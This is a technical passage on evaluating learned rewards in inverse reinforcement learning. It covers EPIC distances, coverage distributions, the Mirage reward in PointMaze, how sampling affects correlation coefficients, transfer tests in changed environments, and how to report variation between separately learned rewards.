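Gleave and colleagues tested the effect of the coverage distribution on learned rewards in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in four ways. Regression fitted a network to the true reward of individual transitions, and preference learning fitted one to comparisons between short trajectories. The other two methods used adversarial IRL (AIRL), which trains a reward to distinguish a demonstrator's moves from a learner's while the learner trains on that reward. One AIRL reward depended only on the state, and the other on both the state and the action.

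They also designed a fifth reward, Mirage, to make the distances misleading. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than the reward at the true goal. The mirage state is far from the agent's starting point, on the opposite side of the wall.

They collected transitions with a policy that acts at random, an expert trained on the true reward, and a mixture that switches between the two with 5% probability at each step. They measured the EPIC distance between each reward and the true one on all three samples. Then they trained nine new policies on each fixed reward in the original maze and nine more in an altered maze with the wall moved. The table shows the distances, converted to correlations, and the average true return of the new policies.

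| Reward | r, random | r, expert | r, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, altered maze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.999 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference learning | 0.991 | 0.980 | 0.994 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.67 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −0.20 | −0.73 | −0.60 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
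| Mirage | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.68 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The four learned rewards rank in the same order on all three samples, and the two with high correlations trained good policies in both mazes. Gleave and colleagues also found that the distance on the mixture closely tracked regret while the rewards were still being learned. They call EPIC fairly robust because each learned reward's distance varied by less than a factor of two. The variation looks larger in terms of r, which ranges from 0.35 to 0.67 for state-only AIRL. Reporting only 0.35 could give quite a different impression from reporting only 0.67.

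The experiment does not compare the learning methods on equal terms, and Gleave and colleagues say that it wasn't meant to. Regression and preference learning received true labels for data from the same kind of distribution as the test. AIRL received 100,000 steps from an expert and no labels, although it had the advantage of being run five times, with only the run with the highest true return kept. IRL algorithms normally learn from demonstrations without reward labels. The demonstrations cover only some of the states, called on-support, and the algorithm has to extrapolate to the off-support states that the demonstrator never visits.

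The Mirage result matters more to an evaluator. On random rollouts, Mirage has a higher correlation with the true reward than any of the learned rewards, yet policies trained on it return about −30, compared with −5 for policies trained on the true reward. The expert's rollouts are even more misleading, because the expert goes straight to the goal and almost never comes near the mirage. Only the mixture exposes the problem, because the expert's moves take the agent around the wall and the random moves then lead it off the direct path.

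Adding an unusual policy is not enough on its own. Gleave and colleagues also sampled from a policy that goes to the corner opposite the goal, and Mirage again had a correlation of almost exactly 1.

The one warning sign in the random rollouts was the wide 95% confidence interval for Mirage's distance, which ran from 0.003 to 0.035. The intervals for the four learned rewards were within 1% of their means. Mirage's interval was probably wide because the estimate depended on how often the random policy happened to reach the mirage. Both ends of the interval round to 1.00 when converted to r, so r hides this variation. When r is close to 1, it makes sense to report the distance or 1 − r as well, and to check whether it varies widely between batches of samples.

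The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards returned −5.4 with the state-only reward and −5.1 with the state-action reward, about as much as a policy trained on the true reward. Policies retrained from scratch on the same final rewards returned −27.3 and −30.7. An evaluator who looked only at AIRL's own policies would therefore have judged both rewards successful.

Gleave and colleagues suggest that AIRL's rewards are reasonable on the transitions that its own policy takes but not on those that a new policy takes while learning. This may well be right for the state-only reward, but it is less convincing for the state-action reward, which has a correlation of −0.73 with the true reward even on the expert's rollouts, and AIRL's policy presumably behaves much like the expert. Alternatively, the policy may have learned its route from earlier versions of the reward and kept to it after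 the reward changed.

### How the range of rewards changes the coefficient

A coefficient can also differ between two samples on which the learned reward is equally accurate. Pearson's r depends on the size of the errors relative to the spread of the true values, so it falls when the true values are close together. Suppose a learned return equals the true return plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true returns have a standard deviation of 5, as they might across good and bad policies, r is 0.98. If their standard deviation is only 0.5, as it might be among an expert's episodes, r is 0.45.

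The correlations between episode returns in PointMaze show this pattern. For the reward from preference learning, r is 0.999 on random rollouts and on the mixture, but only 0.74 on the expert's rollouts. The expert's returns probably differ very little, so small errors can change their order. The lower correlation did not harm the policies trained on the reward.

Gleave and colleagues produced an extreme case by confining the random policy to a tiny square far from the goal. There, the state-action AIRL reward had a higher EPIC correlation with the true reward (0.38) than the regression reward did (0.01), even though policies trained on the AIRL reward are very bad and those trained on the regression reward are near-expert.

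Mixing good and bad policies, by contrast, can inflate the correlation. Suppose a bad policy's true returns average 0 and a good policy's average 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. The learned returns have the same averages and spreads, but within each policy they are unrelated to the true ones. The correlation is 0 for each policy separately and 25/26 ≈ 0.96 for an equal mix of the two. A learned reward can therefore reach 0.96 even if it only distinguishes one policy's episodes from the other's. This is a particular concern for adversarial methods such as AIRL, which train the reward to make that kind of distinction.

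State-only AIRL's returns had correlations of 0.40 on random rollouts and 0.45 on the expert's, but 0.88 on the mixture. The state-action reward's correlations were −0.29 and −0.04 on the separate rollouts and −0.86 on the mixture, so mixing can also strengthen a negative correlation. Mirage's returns still had a correlation of 0.94 on the mixture, although its EPIC correlation had dropped to 0.68.

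For tasks with a goal, the coefficient depends on the share of goal states in the sample. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the true reward is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere,

r = √[p(1 − p)] × gap / (standard deviation of the learned reward)

where p is the share of goal states and the gap is the difference between the average learned reward in goal states and in other states. Suppose the gap is twice the standard deviation within each group. Then r is 0.71 when half the sample consists of goal states and 0.20 when only 1% does. Nothing about the learned reward has changed.

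An evaluator can separate accuracy from range by reporting the standard deviation of the true values in each sample and the scatter of the learned values around a straight line that predicts them from the true values. This scatter is the standard deviation of the learned values times √(1 − r²). In the example with correlations of 0.98 and 0.45, it is 1 in both samples, so the errors are the same size.

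### A sampling procedure

A practical procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the learned reward and train several policies to maximise it, saving checkpoints along the way.
2. Collect separate samples from these policies, a random policy, the demonstrator, and a mixture that switches between the last two during an episode.
3. Compute r and ρ for each sample after correcting for shaping, and report them with the number of episodes, the spread of the true reward and its average.
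4. Search for states that the learned reward overrates.

The policies trained on the learned reward are the most important addition, because they visit the states where that reward is highest. The checkpoints help because early and late policies visit different states. A study that compares several learned rewards should train policies on each one and score every reward on all the samples.

An experiment by Rocamonde and colleagues suggests why the sample should include states visited by policies trained on each reward. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, as the reward for teaching a simulated humanoid to kneel. One of them labelled images as kneeling or not, and they measured the EPIC distance between these labels and the scores of four CLIP models. The distance fell smoothly as the models got larger, but the success rate of the trained policies jumped from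 0% for the three smaller models to 100% for the largest. The images came from checkpoints of a single training run that used the largest model, so they may have missed poses that policies trained on the smaller models would have found. This could partly explain why the distance didn't predict the jump.

The samples should stay separate because a pooled coefficient depends on their proportions. In the example with the bad state, r is 0.98 on the original samples. If one sample in ten comes from the agent that settles in the bad state, r falls to 0.05, and if half do, it falls to −0.64. An evaluator could get almost any value in between by changing the proportions.

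The averages used in the correction should also come from one fixed distribution. In PointMaze, Gleave and colleagues took them from the same rollouts as the transitions, so both changed whenever the sampling policy did. EPIC removes shaping whichever distribution supplies the averages, so fixing that distribution does no harm. DARD is more sensitive than EPIC to the choice of transitions. Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD distances shifted between coverage distributions, so distances measured on different samples are not comparable. Within each distribution, the distances still predicted which rewards would train better policies.

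Reweighting old samples is an easier alternative to collecting new ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses it to improve the reward model. As the language model changes during training, the method periodically retrains the reward model, giving more weight to responses that the current language model is more likely to produce. This improved results in summarisation and chat. An evaluator could weight a correlation in the same way, but the result might depend on very few samples. Of 10,000 samples in the example, only about ten would come from the bad state, and those ten would get nearly all the weight. If no samples came from the bad state, reweighting could not reveal the problem.

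The simplest way to do the search in step 4 is to sort the sampled transitions by learned reward and look at the true reward of those at the top. In the example, the top 0.1% of samples have an average true reward of −1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, similarly advises monitoring examples with extreme rewards during training, because strong optimisation can pick out cases where the correlation no longer holds.

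Sorting by learned reward would miss an overrated state whose learned reward is ordinary, such as a state with a true reward of −1 and a learned reward of 1. In a benchmark, where the true reward is known, the evaluator can also look for such states by putting the two rewards on the same scale and training an agent to maximise the learned reward minus the true one. Potential shaping doesn't change this agent's best policy. A state that the agent finds may still be harmless if other states have higher learned rewards, so the evaluator should check whether policies trained on the learned reward alone also go there.

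This procedure requires policy training, which correlation was supposed to avoid. But the policies only supply samples, so they don't have to be optimal. A policy that fails to learn may, however, miss the states where the reward is wrong. Gleave and colleagues point out that any test that treats the reward as a black box, including the rollout method, can predict behaviour only on the transitions it visits. If training policies is impractical but the simulator can start anywhere, a reasonable substitute is to run short random episodes from points spread across the environment. In PointMaze, some of them would start on the far side of the wall, near the mirage.

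## Testing whether the reward produces the right behaviour in a changed environment

A learned reward should be more useful than a copied policy when the environment changes, because an agent can use it to plan again instead of repeating what the demonstrator did. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a closed train line. Commuters re-route according to how much they care about speed, cost and crowding, so someone could predict their new routes by knowing those preferences, but not by only memorising the old routes.

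Good behaviour in the source environment is weak evidence that a learned reward will produce the right behaviour in a changed one. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a learner ranks three outcomes A, C, B when the true order is A, B, C, so it picks C, the worst outcome, once A is unreachable. If the true rewards are 10, 1 and 0 and the learned reward swaps the last two values, Pearson's r is 0.98 over all three outcomes but −1 over the two that remain.

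### How a reward absorbs its source environment

A reward can also fail in a new environment without any such swap. Suppose a robot stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to the main dock, where the true reward is 10, and the right door leads to a spare dock, where it is 3. The reward in the hall is 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and the episode ends after the robot docks. Going left is worth 9 and going right 2.7.

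An IRL algorithm could explain the robot's behaviour with a reward of 0 for the left door, −6.3 for the right door and 0 at both docks. That reward is harmless in this hall because it equals the true reward plus potential shaping, with Φ set to 9 in the hall, 10 at the main dock and 3 at the spare dock. To test the reward in a changed environment, we can swap the two docks.

| | Source: left door leads to main dock | Target: left door leads to spare dock |
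| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice under the learned reward | Left | Left |
| True return of that choice | 9 | 2.7 |
| Best true return | 9 | 9 |
| Pearson's r after VAL correction | 1 | −1 |

The learned reward still penalises the right door, so the robot now docks at the wrong place. The correlation between the learned and true rewards was 1 in the source environment and is −1 in the target, though neither reward has changed.

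Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the problem with the formula

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

where T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to in the source environment. The learned reward depends only on the state and the action, so the shaping term has the source environment's next state built into it. If the action starts to lead somewhere else, the term no longer cancels over an episode. A reward that takes the actual next state as an input avoids this. In the hall, it would give −6.3 for arriving at the spare dock through either door, and the robot would choose correctly after the swap.

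### State-only rewards and the first transfer tests

The simplest step-by-step version of adversarial IRL produces the kind of reward that misled the robot. Fu and colleagues showed that, with perfect training, the learned reward equals each action's advantage, which measures how much worse the action is than following the best policy in the source environment. In their experiments, agents trained on this reward sometimes only mimicked the expert, even after the environment had changed.

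Their remedy, AIRL, takes the function that distinguishes the demonstrator's moves from the learner's and splits it into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Because g depends only on the current state, it cannot encode which action was best, and h is meant to absorb the shaping. Fu and colleagues proved that in deterministic environments whose true reward depends only on the state, g recovers the true reward and h recovers the value of each state, each up to a constant. An evaluator testing AIRL in a new environment should therefore transfer g and discard h.

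Fu, Luo and Levine also changed how researchers test learned rewards. On their project's web page, they compare the usual evaluation in the training environment to "testing on your training set". They instead learned a reward in one environment and used it to train a new policy in another with different dynamics. They reported that the state-only version of their method still led to optimal or near-optimal behaviour, while methods that ignored shaping failed. The state-only version also recovered the true reward in small random environments with 16 states and four actions.

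Later results were less favourable. Gleave and colleagues retrained policies on a state-only AIRL reward and got far lower returns than with the true reward, in both the original PointMaze and the altered one. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) cite several other papers that found poor transfer, even with soft actor-critic (SAC), a more efficient optimiser. They argue that SAC is part of the cause. SAC maximises the return plus a bonus for acting randomly, and they prove that this bonus leaves an extra term in the learned reward. That term depends on the policy, and therefore on the source dynamics. The proof assumes that the demonstrator maximises the return without the bonus. If the demonstrator had the same bonus, the extra terms would cancel. Zhang, Liu and colleagues recommend learning the reward with PPO and using SAC only to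 train the new policy, and report satisfactory transfer with this combination.

The theory of Fu and colleagues also requires chains of shared predecessors to link all the states in the source environment. Zhang and colleagues show that an environment with two states the agent can never leave may meet this condition but fail a stricter one of their own. Their proof seems to assume part of its conclusion, because it sets the difference between the learned and true rewards to zero before solving for the shaping. An environment that fails the stricter condition is reason for caution, but transfer is not guaranteed in one that meets it.

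A state-only reward also cannot represent a true reward that depends on actions, such as Hopper's penalty for effort. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, call the restriction to states strict. Their method instead compresses states and actions into a representation with as little information about the dynamics as possible.

### Retraining on the reward or copying the policy

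Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a reward transfers better than a policy. Their algorithm, BC-IRL, adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it chooses the same actions as the demonstrator. They compared it with AIRL on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a goal position. During reward learning, the goals lay in a cube with 20 cm sides. The test goals came from cubes with sides of 25, 40 and 55 cm. For each cube, they either trained a new policy on the fixed reward or reused the policy from reward learning without further training.

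| Side of goal cube | BC-IRL, retrained on reward | AIRL, retrained on reward | BC-IRL, copied policy | AIRL, copied policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 94% | 89% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 70% | 57% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 48% | 38% |

With the original goals, policies retrained on the two rewards succeeded in 100% and 96% of attempts, so a test in the source environment would have shown almost no difference between the rewards. In the largest cube, where only about 5% of the goals came from the original region, the success rates were 76% and 34%. The policy retrained on AIRL's reward did no better in that cube than AIRL's own copied policy.

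The comparison somewhat favours rewards, because the retrained agents had extra training on the new goals and the copied policies did not. People would also use a learned reward by retraining an agent, but the gap between the columns measures the combined value of the reward and the extra training.

In a simpler task, a point had to move to the centre of a plane. Szot and colleagues trained new policies for 5 million steps and measured how far from the centre the point ended up.

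| Method | Policy trained alongside the reward | Retrained, original starts | Retrained, new starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

Of the four methods, guided cost learning, an older inverse reinforcement learning method, learned the best policy alongside its reward, but that reward was the worst for training a new policy, even in the unchanged environment.

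AIRL's result has a different explanation. Its three runs varied so much that a single bad run could account for most of the average distance of 0.53. When Szot and colleagues trained for 15 million steps instead of 5 million, the distance fell to 0.08. AIRL's reward peaked very close to the goal but was uniformly low away from the demonstrated routes, so an agent starting elsewhere had little to guide it. The shorter test mainly measured how easy the reward was to learn from, and the longer one measured whether the policy that maximises the reward was right. Both are worth knowing, but a test with a single training budget can't separate them.

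### Two rewards that agree until the agent slips

Changes in the dynamics can have the same effect as new starts or goals. For example, two gridworld rewards that Gleave and colleagues call Path and Cliff have the same best policy when the agent cannot slip. That policy crosses the three-by-three grid along the middle row. If the agent is likely enough to slip, the best policy for Cliff moves to the top row, where the penalty is 1, to avoid the risk of falling into the bottom row, where the penalty is 4.

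The EPIC distance of 0.27 shows a difference between the reward functions that would be missed by training policies in an environment where the agent never slips. It does not show how likely the agent must be to slip before that difference matters.

As a rough calculation, suppose the detour lowers the return by 1 and a fall lowers it by 4. The detour is then worthwhile once the chance of falling exceeds 25%. If Cliff is the true reward and Path is the learned one, an agent trained on Path loses nothing at a 10% chance of falling and about 1 at a 50% chance. The learned reward would have passed a transfer test with only one, mildly slippery target environment, so it makes sense to test several levels of the same change.

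### How small a distance has to be

EPIC comes with a theorem about changed environments. Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret from optimising the learned reward is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is a norm that measures the overall size of the true reward, and K is the coverage multiplier described earlier, which is large if the samples rarely include transitions that the two optimal policies make. The theorem applies to any dynamics for which such a K exists, including dynamics that nobody has tested. As D approaches zero, the regret must also approach zero.

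The grid shows how small D has to be for the bound to be useful. It has nine states and five actions, so there are 9 × 5 × 9 = 405 combinations of state, action and next state. If the coverage distribution is uniform over all of them, K can be as high as 405. With γ = 0.99, the bound is

16 × 405 × ‖R‖ × D / 0.01 = 648,000 × ‖R‖ × D

No policy can lose more than the difference between receiving the highest possible reward forever and receiving the lowest forever. If rewards lie between −M and M, that difference is 2M/0.01 = 200M. The bound is therefore informative only if 648,000 × ‖R‖ × D is less than 200M. When ‖R‖ is close to M, D must be below about 0.0003, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.9999998.

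For Path and Cliff, with D = 0.27, the bound is about 175,000M, nearly 900 times the largest possible loss. With the coverage that Gleave and colleagues used for this example, the theorem gives no bound. That coverage included only the next state that follows when a move succeeds, so a slip has zero probability and no finite K exists for an environment with slipping.

The discount factor doesn't affect the threshold, because 1 − γ appears in both the bound and the largest possible loss. The threshold is therefore D < 1/(8K), again with ‖R‖ close to M. K is at least 1, so even with ideal coverage D would have to be below 0.125, which means a correlation above 0.97. In a task where most rewards are zero, ‖R‖ may be much smaller than M, and the threshold rises in proportion. But the correlations papers usually report, between about 0.5 and 0.95, are too low for this theorem to give a useful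 guarantee in most tasks.

Such correlations may still be useful, because the theorem covers the worst case and a typical learned reward may do far better. Evidence that it does has to come from experiments.

### An experiment with shifting recommendations

Tran and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2026. Their method, LowRank, learns the rewards of several agents that act in the same environment but have different preferences. It first estimates how each agent chooses, treating every agent's choices as a mixture of a few shared patterns. The method can estimate what an agent would do in a state it never visited, as long as enough different agents have visited that state. It then uses these estimates to work out each agent's reward.

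The method was tested in three simulated environments. In FourRooms an agent collects coloured objects, in Highway it drives among other cars, and in RecSim a user clicks on recommended items. The method was compared with GenPQR and IQ-Learn, which were run separately for each agent, and with Multi-intent, which sorts the agents into four groups. Pearson's r was measured separately for on-support states, which the agent had visited, and off-support states, which only other agents had visited.

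The table gives the off-support correlations with eight agents, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Environment | Recorded decisions per agent | LowRank | GenPQR | IQ-Learn | Multi-intent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highway | 100 | 0.88 | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0.30 |
| Highway | 500 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| FourRooms | 100 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| FourRooms | 500 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
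| RecSim | 100 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| RecSim | 500 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.35 |

Tran and colleagues plotted the on-support and off-support correlations for between 100 and 10,000 decisions per agent. LowRank had the highest off-support correlation throughout. The methods that treat each agent separately came close to it only in Highway at 10,000 decisions, when each driver's data had become broad enough. In the other two environments, more data from the same agent still left the same gaps. Treating all the agents as one didn't help either, because it averaged out their different preferences.

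A further experiment supports the explanation that coverage is what matters. At selected states, Tran and colleagues deleted observations from the agents whose choices contributed most to one of the shared patterns. At control states, they deleted the same number of observations without targeting that pattern. Error in the targeted pattern rose with the number of deletions and made up most of the additional error. Losing data from particular kinds of agent was therefore worse than losing the same amount at random.

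Tran and colleagues ran the transfer test in RecSim, where each simulated user chooses among ten items or skips them all, and loses interest in a topic after five to eight clicks on it. They then made each user's favourite topic appear less often. This pushes the user towards other topics, producing click histories that are missing from that user's own data. For each learned reward, they calculated the best policy under the new recommendations and expressed that policy's true return as a percentage of the highest possible return.

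When the recommendations were unchanged, IQ-Learn and a behaviour-cloned policy were competitive with LowRank. Differences appeared as the policies spent more time in off-support states.

| Method | Change in return for each additional 0.1 of visits in off-support states |
| --- | --- |
| LowRank | +2.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3.2 to 8.3) |
| IQ-Learn | −17.1 percentage points |
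| GenPQR | −17.6 percentage points |

At this rate, an IQ-Learn policy that made 30% of its visits to off-support states would lose about half of the achievable return. The LowRank result is consistent with anything from no loss to a loss of 3 points for each 0.1.

The ranking matches the correlations in the previous table, where IQ-Learn and GenPQR both had off-support correlations of 0.2 or lower in RecSim. A correlation pooled over all states could have hidden this weakness if most samples came from familiar states.

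The transfer test covers only RecSim, because plausible changes to the dynamics of FourRooms and Highway didn't push the agents clearly off-support. The simulated users choose in the way that the method assumes. The target dynamics were also known exactly, which removed the optimiser as a source of error but would be unusual in practice. Every state counted as "off-support" had been visited by some other agent, so the test favours a method that can use other agents' data, and it doesn't measure how well LowRank would do in states that no agent had visited. Tran and colleagues say that a test on real behavioural data remains to be done.

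LowRank also assumes that the true rewards in each state average zero over the actions, which lets it choose among the many rewards that explain the same behaviour. If this assumption is false, the learned reward can contain shaping from the source dynamics. In the hall with two doors, the method would give 3.15 for the left door, −3.15 for the right door and 0 at both docks, and the robot would again choose the wrong door after the swap. The correlations could not reveal this problem because Tran and colleagues normalised the true rewards in the same way before comparing them with the learned rewards. They list relaxing the assumption as future work.

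### Similar weights and good test returns

Some IRL methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a path's length and jerkiness. Researchers can then compare the learned weights with the true ones. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) examines both this practice and the alternative of measuring the true return of the behaviour that the learned weights produce.

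Alignment, a common measure of how similar two rewards' weights are, is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance in a sample, alignment equals Pearson's r between the two rewards on that sample, so alignment's weaknesses also matter for correlation.

In Wilde and Alonso-Mora's first example, a user weights path length and jerk equally, at 0.5 each. Estimate A gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and estimate B gives 0.6 and 0.4. Both estimates have an alignment of 0.98 with the true weights. A planner then chose the best path for each estimate in two versions of a navigation task that differed in the position of the goal.

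| | True return, first goal | True return, second goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True weights | −5.84 | −3.39 |
| Estimate A | −5.92 | −3.56 |
| Estimate B | −6.36 | −3.39 |

A is clearly better than B for the first goal, but B is perfect for the second and A is not. Alignment could not distinguish them, and choosing by the return in either version would have given the wrong estimate for the other.

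They also proved that neither measure limits the worst-case damage. Even when alignment is just below 1, the loss in return can be arbitrarily large. And unless an estimate is guaranteed to achieve the best possible return in training, there are test environments where its share of the best return can be arbitrarily close to zero.

To see how often this matters in less contrived cases, they drew 100 random sets of weights for each of three robot tasks. They used each set in turn as the true weights or as an estimate. Repeating this with 40 random seeds gave 1,000 combinations of user and environment. For each combination, they calculated the correlation between alignment and the share of the best return achieved, and then the correlation between the share achieved in training and the share achieved in a test environment.

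| Task | Alignment and return: mean r (range) | Training and test return: mean r (range) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation | 0.41 (−0.30 to 0.96) | 0.44 (−0.50 to 0.97) |
| Driving | 0.45 (−0.39 to 0.96) | 0.48 (−0.57 to 0.90) |
| Serving drinks | 0.45 (−0.06 to 0.87) | 0.80 (−0.21 to 1.00) |

The ranges are more informative than the means, because alignment predicted the return almost perfectly for some users and environments, while for others better-aligned weights tended to give worse behaviour. One reason is that the planner's output can change abruptly. Many different weights lead to the same path around an obstacle, until a small further change sends the robot round the other side.

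Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew the estimates at random instead of learning them, so the results show how the measures behave over a wide range of errors, including many that a competent algorithm would not make. The correlations could be quite different among estimates that real algorithms produce. Still, a single test environment is a poor basis for judging a reward. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest using several, and possibly searching for the ones where the learned reward does worst.

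### Running a transfer test

A transfer test needs one learned reward, several target environments and a few control policies:

1. Freeze the learned reward and record which part of it will be transferred.
2. Choose the target environments, and include the source environment as a baseline.
3. In each environment, train new policies from scratch on the learned reward.
4. Train other policies on the true reward, with the same algorithm, the same number of steps and the same number of random seeds.
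5. Measure the true return of all these policies, of a random policy and of the policy copied from the source environment.
6. Normalise the returns and plot them against the correlations.

A useful target environment changes what the agent has to do. If the copied policy still achieves nearly the best return, the environment has not changed enough to test the reward. It helps to vary one thing at a time, such as the starting positions, the available routes or the chance of slipping, and to use several levels of each change. At least one target should remove the outcome that the agent prefers in the source environment, because the learner with the ranking A, C, B fails only when that outcome is unavailable.

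The policies trained on the true reward show whether the task is learnable with that algorithm and budget. If they do badly, a bad result for the learned reward is uninformative. If they do well and the policies trained on the learned reward do not, the learned reward may be wrong or just hard to learn from. The evaluator can often tell which by scoring both sets of policies under the learned reward. If the policy trained on the true reward scores higher than the other, the optimiser has missed a better policy, and longer training may help. If it scores lower, the learned reward is wrong, because it ranks the worse behaviour higher.

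Raw returns are hard to compare between environments, so the evaluator can convert them to

normalised return = (return − random return) / (best return − random return)

where all the returns are true returns. A score of 0 means no better than acting at random, and 1 means as good as the best known policy. In a small environment, the evaluator can calculate the best return exactly. In a large one, the policy trained on the true reward is the usual substitute, but it may not be the best available. In the altered PointMaze, for instance, a policy trained on a reward learned from preferences did slightly better than the one trained on the true reward. It is therefore safer to use the highest return that any policy achieved. If the best and random returns are close together, small differences produce extreme scores, and the raw returns are more reliable.

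Each point in the plot is one learned reward in one environment, with its correlation on the horizontal axis and its normalised return on the vertical axis. The plot is worth drawing twice. The first version uses correlations from the source environment, which show what someone could have predicted before the change. The second uses correlations computed on samples from the target environment, including states that the retrained policies visit, with any correction that depends on the dynamics recomputed for that environment.

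For the robot with the swapped docks, choosing a door at random gives a return of 5.85, so docking at the wrong place has a normalised return of (2.7 − 5.85)/(9 − 5.85) = −1. In the first version, with VAL-corrected correlations, the point for the target environment has a correlation of 1 and a return of −1, because the source correlation did not reveal the error. In the second version, the correlation and the return are both −1. A reward whose point moves like this was accurate only for the source dynamics. If the point stays at a high correlation and a low return in both versions, either the samples still miss the states that matter, or the errors in those states are too small to affect the coefficient but large enough to change the agent's choice.

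## Reporting variation between separately learned rewards

Running an IRL algorithm twice usually produces two different rewards, even from the same demonstrations, because the networks start from random weights and training uses random samples. If one of these rewards has a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward, the other may have a different correlation. The ± that papers often print after a correlation doesn't always measure this variation between runs, though readers may assume it does.

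*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends AIRL to tasks with several agents. It compares the resulting method, MA-AIRL, with MA-GAIL, the corresponding extension of GAIL, on three simulated tasks. In navigation, three agents cooperate to reach three landmarks. In communication, a speaker and a listener cooperate to reach a particular landmark. In keep-away, one agent heads for a target while an adversary tries to infer the target's location from the agent's behaviour and block the way.

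For each task, the researchers trained experts on the true rewards and recorded 200 episodes of 50 steps. Each algorithm then learned a separate reward for every agent, without information about whether the agents were cooperating or competing. The coefficients measure the correlation between the trajectories' true returns and their scores under the learned reward.

| Task | Coefficient | MA-GAIL | MA-AIRL |
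| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation | Spearman's ρ | 0.792 ± 0.085 | 0.934 ± 0.015 |
| Navigation | Pearson's r | 0.556 ± 0.081 | 0.882 ± 0.028 |
| Communication | Spearman's ρ | 0.879 ± 0.059 | 0.936 ± 0.080 |
| Communication | Pearson's r | 0.612 ± 0.093 | 0.848 ± 0.099 |
| Keep-away, agent | Spearman's ρ | 0.424 | 0.534 |
| Keep-away, agent | Pearson's r | 0.497 | 0.720 |
| Keep-away, adversary | Spearman's ρ | 0.653 | 0.907 |
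| Keep-away, adversary | Pearson's r | 0.392 | 0.667 |

MA-AIRL has the higher coefficient in every row. According to the caption for the two cooperative tasks, the mean and variance are "across N independently learned reward functions for N agents". N is three in navigation and two in communication. The ± therefore measures how much the agents' rewards differ, not how much the results would vary between training runs.

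With only two agents, the mean and the ± determine both coefficients. If the ± is a sample standard deviation, MA-AIRL's Spearman coefficients in the communication task were 0.99 and 0.88, and its Pearson coefficients were 0.92 and 0.78. (The caption calls the ± a variance, but a variance of 0.080 would put one of the Spearman coefficients above 1.) The two agents, a speaker and a listener, do different jobs, so the difference between their coefficients doesn't show how much the coefficients would vary between training runs.

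The agents' rewards are also not statistically independent. The algorithm collects its trajectories from all the agents acting together, so if one agent's policy goes wrong, that affects the data used to learn every reward. The ± in the same paper's tables of returns, however, comes from different random seeds for training the policies.

Better evidence for MA-AIRL's advantage is that it appears in all three tasks, each of which required a separate training run. If the two methods were equally good, MA-AIRL would have a one in eight chance of winning all three. This gives the ranking some support, but it doesn't show how large the difference would be in a new run.

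### Fixing the checkpoint in advance

MA-GAIL's figures also depend on when training stopped, because its correlation with the true reward in navigation fell sharply during training. MA-GAIL's reward is the logarithm of a classifier's estimated probability that a move came from the expert. As the learner gets better at imitating the expert, the classifier becomes less able to distinguish them, so the probability approaches 0.5 and the reward approaches −0.69 for every move. The remaining variation in the reward carries less and less information about the task.

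The gap between the two methods would have been smaller at an early checkpoint, so evaluators should choose the checkpoint before looking at any correlation with the true reward. They could fix the number of training steps in advance or stop when the match with the demonstrations levels off, and they should apply the same rule to every method. Picking the checkpoint with the highest correlation uses information that would be unavailable in an application where the true reward is unknown.

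### Where the variation comes from

Four things can change when someone repeats an experiment.

| Source | What changes | How to measure it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | The episodes that the expert happened to produce | Record new demonstrations and learn from them |
| Reward run | Initial weights, the order of the data, random exploration | Repeat the whole learning procedure with a new seed |
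| Evaluation samples | The episodes used to compute the correlation | Resample those episodes |
| Policy training | Initial weights and exploration of the new policy | Train several policies on the same frozen reward |

Which sources of variation matter depends on the claim. Someone who plans to use one particular reward network needs to know how well that network correlates with the true reward, so the only relevant variation in the coefficient comes from the evaluation samples. Supporting a claim about an algorithm requires several reward-learning runs. If the claim is that the algorithm can recover a reward from any 200 demonstrations of a task, each run should also use a new set of demonstrations. The spread between runs then reflects both the choice of demonstrations and randomness in training. To separate the two, the evaluator can, for example, record three sets of demonstrations and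 run the algorithm three times on each.

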